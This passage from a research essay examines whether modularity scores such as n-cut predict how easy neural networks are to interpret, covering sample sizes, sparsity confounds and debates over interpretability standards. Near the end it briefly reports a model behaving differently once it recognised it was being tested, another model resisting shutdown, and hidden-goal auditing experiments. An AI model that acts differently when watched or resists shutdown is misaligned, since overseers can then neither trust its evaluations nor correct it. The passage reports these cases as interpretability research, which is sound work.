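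Normalizing each neuron's weights wouldn't necessarily protect a modularity score from this kind of fragility, because the path norm is fragile even though it already accounts for the neuron rescaling that can distort n-cut. Zhang and Louis recommend checking every new measure by making small changes to the training. For modularity, researchers could train the same network with a slightly different learning rate and see whether the score changes while the circuits stay the same size. If circuit size changes too, the change in the score isn't a flaw in the measure. Test error is known to be fairly stable under such changes, but circuit size may not be.

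### How many networks the test needs

To decide whether a correlation r between a score and an outcome is statistically significant, researchers compute

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r<sup>2</sup>)

where n is the number of networks. With five networks, t has to exceed 3.182 to reach p < 0.05, so r has to exceed 0.878. That would apply to Nainani's experiment, which had one network for each of five training methods, if someone computed n-cuts for those networks. A moderately useful score would almost certainly fail this test. With ten networks, r still has to exceed 0.632.

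A study should also be large enough to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that exists. For an 80% chance at the same significance level, the approximate number of networks is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]<sup>2</sup> + 3

where artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. A correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 networks, 0.3 takes about 85, and 0.2 takes about 194.

Measurement noise raises the number of networks needed. In the earlier example, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.27, which would take about 103 networks to detect instead of 29. Measuring each outcome four times and averaging raised the observed correlation to 0.35, which would take about 64 networks. But that requires 256 measurements, compared with 103 if each network is measured once. If training a network takes little work and interpreting one takes a lot, it's better to study more networks than to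 repeat measurements. Researchers still need to repeat some measurements to find out how noisy the outcome is.

These formulas assume independent networks, and networks from the same recipe aren't independent. Suppose a study has ten recipes with m = 10 seeds each. The 100 networks carry about as much information as

100 / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC of the score × ICC of the outcome]

independent networks. Here the ICC is the share of the variance that lies between recipes, instead of between seeds of the same recipe. If it is 0.8 for the score and 0.6 for the outcome (invented values), the 100 networks are worth only about 19. This is another reason to vary the recipe widely, instead of training hundreds of copies of two recipes.

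The team's question is about networks from a single recipe. To answer it, researchers can subtract each recipe's average from the scores and outcomes, then correlate what remains. With ten recipes, this means estimating ten averages instead of one, which uses nine more degrees of freedom, so detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 94 networks instead of 85. Training ten seeds per recipe would give 100 networks, just enough. The test would probably need more, though, because differences between seeds are small, so noise would weaken the correlation more than in a mixed collection.

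### Comparing the score with cheap rivals

Even a strong correlation wouldn't justify using a modularity score if counting non-zero weights worked equally well. Partial correlation estimates how strongly the score and the outcome are related after accounting for sparsity:

partial correlation = (r<sub>SO</sub> − r<sub>SP</sub> × r<sub>OP</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>SP</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − r<sub>OP</sub><sup>2</sup>)]

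Here S is the modularity score, O the outcome and P the sparsity. Nobody has measured these correlations across many networks, so the following values are invented. Suppose score and outcome correlate at 0.6, score and sparsity at 0.8, and outcome and sparsity at 0.7. Then

partial correlation = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09

A modularity score can have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and still add almost nothing to what sparsity already predicts. Here, sparsity alone explains 49.0% of the variance in the outcome, and adding the modularity score raises this to 49.4%. Detecting a partial correlation this small would take about 900 networks.

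Controlling for sparsity could remove a real effect, because modularity might shrink circuits by making networks sparse. That matters for explaining why circuits are small, but the team only wants to know which network to study. If it can decide that from sparsity alone, it doesn't need the modularity score.

The simple formula for partial correlation removes only a straight-line relationship with sparsity. If circuit size changes quickly with sparsity in some ranges and slowly in others, some of the effect of sparsity will remain, and researchers may mistake it for an effect of modularity. They can avoid this by comparing networks that have the same number of non-zero weights but different n-cuts.

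The other rival predictors should include the network's size, its accuracy and the average n-cut of its shuffled copies. If that average predicts circuit size as well as the network's own n-cut does, the arrangement of the weights doesn't matter for the prediction, and the apparent effect of modularity comes from having a few large weights and many small ones.

### An example with human outcomes

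In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard measures of explanation quality predict how people respond to explanations. They studied eight versions of Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when the feature is added to different sets of other features. The versions differ in what they substitute for absent features.

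The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and card payments. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four most influential features. They decided whether it was risky, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers assigned versions of the explanation at random, didn't tell participants which one they were seeing, and included cases without an explanation as a control.

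They then used regression to predict the participants' responses from the measures of quality. In simplified form, the model for clarity was

log-odds of a "clear" rating = b × quality measure + effects of case difficulty, experience and participant

If b is positive, explanations that do better on the measure are clearer to people, after allowing for the other factors. None of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations, which concentrate on fewer features, went with *lower* confidence, although researchers usually assume that they are easier to understand. (The direction is easy to get wrong, because the sparsity measure in the study falls as explanations become sparser. N-cut invites the same mistake.)

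The results for the individual versions fit this finding. Participants found the sparsest version more confusing than average, with odds of a "clear" rating 0.68 times the average. The least sparse version raised the odds of higher confidence by a factor of 1.58 compared with no explanation. No version significantly improved the accuracy of decisions, but these estimates are imprecise. The highest odds ratio was 1.19 (95% interval roughly 0.8 to 1.7), so a useful improvement is still possible.

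These results are about explanations of single predictions and may not apply to circuits. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success, since a good explanation should make people less confident when the model is likely to be wrong. But the study shows that a plausible proxy for ease of understanding can be unrelated, or negatively related, to what people report.

Researchers could copy much of the design to test modularity scores. Each analyst would study circuits from several networks without knowing their scores, then predict the networks' behavior on new inputs. The networks should appear in random order because people improve with practice. In the Shapley study, participants reviewed cases faster as they gained experience. If the modular networks came last, they would seem easier to understand than they are.

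In the Shapley study, sparsity varied from case to case, so thousands of reviews gave thousands of combinations of sparsity and response. But a network has only one modularity score. If analysts wrote 3,735 reviews of circuits from five networks, there would still be only five scores to correlate, and the correlation would still have to exceed 0.878.

### Training on a score and forecasting from it

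A modularity score can pass a test of forecasting and fail a test of modular training, or the reverse. In the first test, researchers train networks without changing the training method and check whether the score ranks them by how easy they are to interpret. In the second, they randomly assign networks to different strengths of a modularity penalty and check whether the penalty makes the networks easier to interpret.

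Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a quantity that predicts an outcome without causing it. A support vector machine is a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Training selects the smallest weights that separate the training data by a required margin. Larger weights mean that the classes lie closer together, which allows a higher error rate on new data. But doubling the weights after training leaves every classification, and therefore the error rate, unchanged. The size of the weights predicts the error because of how training selects them. Modularity might likewise predict small circuits without causing them, for example because both appear in networks that have learned a simple solution.

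The opposite can happen if a penalty shrinks circuits mainly by making networks sparse, as it may have in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues. When every network scores 0.99, the score cannot rank them.

If training networks to be modular failed to make them more interpretable, that would also be weak evidence against using modularity scores to predict interpretability. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons not to judge a complexity measure by penalizing it during training. The penalty may make the network harder to train, so that the measure never improves. Or ordinary training may already keep the measure low, so an added penalty changes little even if the measure matters.

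A good test of training with a modularity penalty would use several penalty strengths, with equally sparse networks as controls. Nainani suggested something similar, making networks less modular by reducing the number of swaps, but reported results only with and without swaps. In a forecasting study, researchers should analyze networks trained with a modularity penalty separately from ordinary ones, because mixing in a few extremely modular networks could produce a large correlation even if there were none among the ordinary networks.

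### When a forecast is worth its cost

A correlation of 0.3 sounds weak. If the score and the outcome are normally distributed, it puts a random pair of networks in the right order only about 60% of the time. But the team needs to choose one network out of ten, and even a weak forecast helps with that. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected saving from choosing the network with the best score is

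saving = r × 1.54 × standard deviation of the outcome

Suppose a network takes 100 hours to analyze on average, with a standard deviation of 20 hours. A score with a correlation of 0.3 would save about 9 hours compared with choosing a network at random. If computing the scores takes an hour of someone's time, using them saves time overall at any correlation above about 0.03.

If the standard deviation were only 2 hours, the saving would be less than an hour and might not justify computing the scores. The spread could realistically be this small because the ten networks come from the same recipe. The team would need to know how much networks like these differ in difficulty before deciding whether any score is worth using.

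A modularity score doesn't have to be very accurate to be better than nothing, but it also has to add information to measures that are easier to compute, which is much harder. In the invented example with partial correlations, sparsity had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, so choosing the sparsest network would save about 21.5 hours. Using the modularity score as well would save another six minutes.

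If people analyzed 85 networks at 100 hours each, the test would also take 8,500 hours. If each use of the score saved 9 hours, a team would have to use it more than 900 times to recover that time. Researchers could shorten the test by measuring circuit size automatically in all the networks and studying only a small sample by hand.

### How existing studies compare

No existing study was designed to meet these requirements, and most had other aims. None of the studies in the table used a modularity score to predict how well networks held out from the analysis could be interpreted.

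| Study | Networks | Modularity score from weights | Interpretability outcome | Accounts for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* | Ten with dropout and ten without, per dataset | n-cut | None | No outcome to test |
| Filan and colleagues | Image classifiers from many recipes | n-cut, absolute and relative | None | No outcome to test |
| Hod and colleagues | Five per small design, one per ImageNet design | Clusters, but no ranking of networks | Importance and coherence of clusters | No |
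| Béna and Goodman | Many toy networks | Q, with modules fixed in advance | Functional specialization | No, Q depends only on the number of connections |
| *Seeing is Believing* | Small networks on simple tasks | None | Visual inspection, error after pruning | On one toy problem |
| Nainani | Five, one per training method | None | Circuit size and logit difference | Partly, through an L1 penalty |
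| Golechha and colleagues | One modular and one ordinary per dataset, for circuits | C | Circuit size | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Sparse and dense language models | None | Circuit edges at a fixed loss, predictions of errors | Sparsity is what they varied |
| Saha and colleagues | Recurrent, image and language models | None | Separation of functions known in advance | No |

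## Why researchers disagree about the scores

A large, well-designed study would settle some of the arguments about modularity scores, but not all of them, because researchers also disagree about what a score should measure.

### What a score should measure

Filan and colleagues call clusterability a "graph-theoretic analog to modularity", which leaves open how much of modularity it captures. The best argument for starting with the graph is that researchers can compute n-cut without deciding which inputs matter or what functions the network performs.

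The opposing view is that a module is defined by what it does, so the graph is the wrong thing to measure. Lange and colleagues assume that structural modularity is useful only to the extent that it supports distinct functions. They add that strict separation could be counterproductive, because distinct functions often need to share information. In a cluttered scene, for example, identifying an object and locating it each make the other easier. A network could have separate parts for these two tasks with strong connections between them, and those connections would make it look less modular when measured by n-cut.

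Lange and colleagues base one of their measures on a definition by Lipson (2007), under which a part is less modular the more its effect on the system's function varies with what happens outside the part. For example, a neuron's contribution is self-contained if removing the neuron always adds the same amount to the network's error. But if removing it does harm only when a second neuron is active, the two probably belong to the same module. This definition requires a task, so the same network could be modular for one task and not for another.

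A more ambitious proposal defines modularity by the information that passes between parts of a network. Its supporters regard n-cut and Q as ad hoc measures borrowed from graph theory. They object that the graph used to compute these scores omits biases, even though a bias can determine whether a ReLU neuron activates.

Mutual information, the number of bits that the activations of two parts have in common, is the obvious quantity to use, but it can be high even when no information passes between the parts. Suppose one part of a network counts the ducks in a picture and another counts the shadows, with no connection between them. Pictures with more ducks usually have more shadows, so the two parts still have high mutual information.

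The proposed solution is to intervene. Researchers would set part B to activations drawn from its usual range, regardless of the input, and observe part C. The information that B sends to C would then be

I(B → C) = sum over b and c of P(b) × P(c | do(b)) × log<sub>2</sub>[P(c | do(b)) / P(c)]

P(b) and P(c) are how often the activation patterns b and c normally occur, and P(c | do(b)) is how often c occurs when researchers force B to take the value b. In the duck example, forcing one part to change has no effect on the other, so the measure is correctly zero.

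To score a whole network, researchers would measure how much information the two modules exchange under every possible two-way split, then divide the average by the minimum. If the average is 10 bits and the minimum is 2, the score is 5. A single neuron usually exchanges little information with the rest of the network, so the score also needs a correction for unequal module sizes, which its supporters haven't specified.

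The formula's supporters also had no proof that it was right. They had checked it only in a thought experiment with coin tosses, and it fails in a slightly different example. Let A be a coin toss, let B copy A, and let C be 1 only if A and B differ. Normally C is always 0, so P(c) is zero when c is 1. When researchers force B to random values, C is 1 half the time, so the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite amount of information. Replacing P(c) with C's distribution during the interventions gives zero instead, because C is 1 half the time whichever value B takes. The sensible answer is 1 bit, since B completely determines C once A is known. Computing the information separately for each value of A gives that answer, but in a real network this would require many interventions on every input.

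Critics raised two other objections. The first is that the distribution of many activations at once is hard to estimate. Even with only ten levels per activation, a layer of 100 neurons has 10<sup>100</sup> possible patterns. One suggestion is to train a second network to predict one part's activations from another's, and to use its error as an estimate. But on ordinary data this method would again measure shared information, so researchers would have to combine it with interventions.

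The other objection is that activations have no distribution until someone chooses the inputs. Supporters answer that the training data are the natural choice, because the network learned to handle them. The score would then describe a network together with a dataset. That seems acceptable for interpretability, since the circuits researchers find also depend on the inputs they use.

An information measure would take far more computation than n-cut. A network of 100 neurons can be split into two modules in about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> ways, so researchers could test only a sample. The supporters suggest a weight-based score might guide the search if it correlates with information flow. Researchers could check for that correlation on small networks. If the two measures ranked networks similarly, the team with ten networks could use n-cut, whichever definition is better in theory.

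### What the score is for

Researchers also judge the scores according to what they want to use them for. The team with ten networks wants to forecast which one will be easiest to interpret. Hod and colleagues wanted to find groups of neurons worth studying within a network, and Golechha and colleagues wanted a training target.

A team forecasting interpretability needs a score that it can compare across networks, and it can then discard the groups. An analyst who wants to locate interesting parts of a network needs good groups and may never use the score. A score used as a training target has to vary smoothly with the weights, and raising it has to change the network in a useful way.

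Researchers' choice of definition can depend on how they plan to use the score. Golechha and colleagues considered measures based on entropy, which they say "capture the essence of modularity", but rejected them because gradient descent can't optimize them. That wouldn't be a reason to reject a score used only to predict interpretability. Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, rather than on n-cut itself, because a graph is easier to divide into *k* groups when its *k*-th eigenvalue is small.

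Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks modular without using a score during training. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden neuron one of *c* tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by a number β between 0 and 1, and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(*c* − 1). With four tags and β at 0.5, weights within a group become 2.5 times as large and weights between groups half as large, which leaves the average size unchanged. If networks trained from this start were easier to interpret, modular training would have succeeded even if n-cut scores couldn't be used to rank those networks by interpretability.

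Failure at one purpose therefore doesn't show that the scores fail at others. Even for a single purpose, the verdict can depend on which outcome a researcher wants. Golechha and colleagues trained modular networks that had smaller circuits, but the modules were no more specialized. Researchers can call the training a success or a failure depending on whether they want small circuits or modules with clear functions.

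### Whether the null results used the wrong scale

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may not have worked because it "operates on the wrong level of granularity". This is plausible. If one module detected wheels and another detected fur, neither would look specialized in a test based on classes such as trucks and cats, because cars also have wheels and dogs also have fur.

"Granularity" could mean several things, though, and each leads to a different experiment. The modules might be the wrong size, since Golechha and colleagues chose four groups arbitrarily and recommend fitting the number to the task. The modules might also be too shallow, since the measure applies to one weight matrix at a time. Researchers could build deeper ones by matching each group's outputs to the same group's inputs in the next layer. Or the subtasks might be wrong, as in the example of wheels and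 fur.

Whichever version is right, it has to predict a difference between modular and ordinary networks, and none has been found so far. Groups specialized in both modular and ordinary image classifiers, and hardly specialized in either kind of language model trained on chemistry questions. Golechha and colleagues suspect that specialization depends on whether a network's features are localized. If researchers find a scale at which the modules specialize, they will still need to check groups in an ordinary network, which might specialize just as much at that scale.

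The defense is testable only if its supporters say in advance which scales they will try and which result would make them abandon it. For example, they could predict that modules specialize more than groups in ordinary networks for at least one number of groups between 2 and 32. If that prediction failed after they corrected for the number of attempts, they would have to stop blaming the number of groups. Golechha and colleagues also propose detecting subtasks automatically instead of specifying them. That would be a fair test if the detector found the subtasks on one set of inputs and the researchers measured specialization on another, using the same procedure for modular and ordinary networks.

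The defense would be unfalsifiable if researchers responded to every null result by searching at another scale, or if they defined a subtask as whatever a module does. Under that definition, even a random group of neurons would be specialized.

Golechha and colleagues found that one module important for recognizing ships also helped with airplanes and birds, and they point out that all three have a pointed front. They offer this only as the kind of theme that future work might find. But there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and an imaginative person could find a theme for many of them. Deer, dogs and horses have four legs, and cars, ships and trucks carry cargo. The pointed-front theme would be better supported if it correctly predicted a result, such as that removing the module reduces accuracy more on pictures of ships with a visible bow than on pictures of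 ships seen from behind.

### What counts as success

Researchers also disagree about what interpretability work should achieve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a more important goal. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince you that you had made progress toward that goal.

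They adopted this standard partly because of their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They say they would have progressed faster by judging the autoencoders on proxy tasks instead of sparsity and reconstruction error. It was unclear what a lower but still substantial error meant. They learned more by testing whether classifiers built on dictionary features worked better on new kinds of data, and found that these classifiers mostly didn't.

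One of their examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

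Nanda and colleagues want researchers to validate a finding with evidence that isn't expressed purely in interpretability concepts. Circuit size is such a concept, so by their standard, predicting it doesn't yet show that a modularity score is useful. They would accept a task that tests understanding, such as an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Repeating this experiment with many models would show whether people find the goals faster in models with better modularity scores.

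Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first. To investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning and changed the prompt, and found that the resistance came from confusion over conflicting instructions. If such methods are enough, it hardly matters how cleanly a network's weights divide. They also demand stronger justification for work on toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because the findings may not carry over to the most capable models. Most of the evidence on modularity scores comes from networks no larger than these.

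Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, they argue that dictionary-based classifiers failed on new data because the training data didn't determine which features would generalize, so good results on similar data proved little.

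A critic could object that people might find hidden goals faster in modular models only because those models are also sparser. If so, modularity scores would not predict how well people can interpret models that are modular but not sparse.

The evidence researchers need depends on how they use the scores. Joshi and colleagues distinguish associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next kind. Predicting interpretability from the scores requires only an association, but recommending modular training requires evidence that such training makes networks easier to interpret. To claim that a particular network was easy to interpret *because* it was modular, researchers would have to know how easy it would have been to interpret if it had been less modular.

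Researchers can easily move from one claim to a stronger one without noticing. For example, "modular training produced smaller circuits" can turn into "modularity makes circuits smaller". In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

In practice, the two sides would run many of the same experiments. Nanda and colleagues warn that optimizing too hard for a proxy task can produce methods that exploit its quirks, and they recommend testing on different data. They would probably be willing to use a score while it works, whereas Joshi and colleagues want to know the conditions under which it will fail. Joshi and colleagues accept that methods without known failure conditions may be good enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical uses. The team's choice is exploratory, since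 a bad forecast would only add some hours of work, so the pragmatic standard seems right here. That standard wouldn't be enough if a developer cited a high modularity score as evidence that analysts hadn't missed anything dangerous.

Other researchers think the pragmatists ask for practical results too early. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their work would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Someone who studies modularity to learn why networks develop the structure they do could accept that n-cut is useless for forecasting and still think it worth measuring. Nanda and colleagues allow for curiosity-driven work but suggest a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which researchers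 should look for a proxy task.

### Which disagreements data could settle

Experiments could show whether n-cut tracks information flow, whether modules specialize at a different scale, and whether a score helps people find hidden goals, but they couldn't settle what "modular" should mean. Two researchers might agree that a dropout network has a low n-cut only because many of its neurons are near-copies, yet disagree about whether to call it modular. They could avoid this argument by reporting clusterability and functional specialization separately.

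Data alone can't determine whether to define interpretability by small circuits, clear functions or success on practical tasks, because the choice depends on what people want interpretability for. But once a team chooses an outcome, such as the hours an analyst needs, it can use data to test which definition predicts that outcome best.

Both sides would have to agree in advance on the score and the outcome it should predict. Otherwise, if n-cut failed to predict the hours spent on circuits, supporters of information-based measures could reply that they never thought n-cut measured modularity. If it succeeded, a pragmatist could reply that those hours were the wrong outcome to predict.
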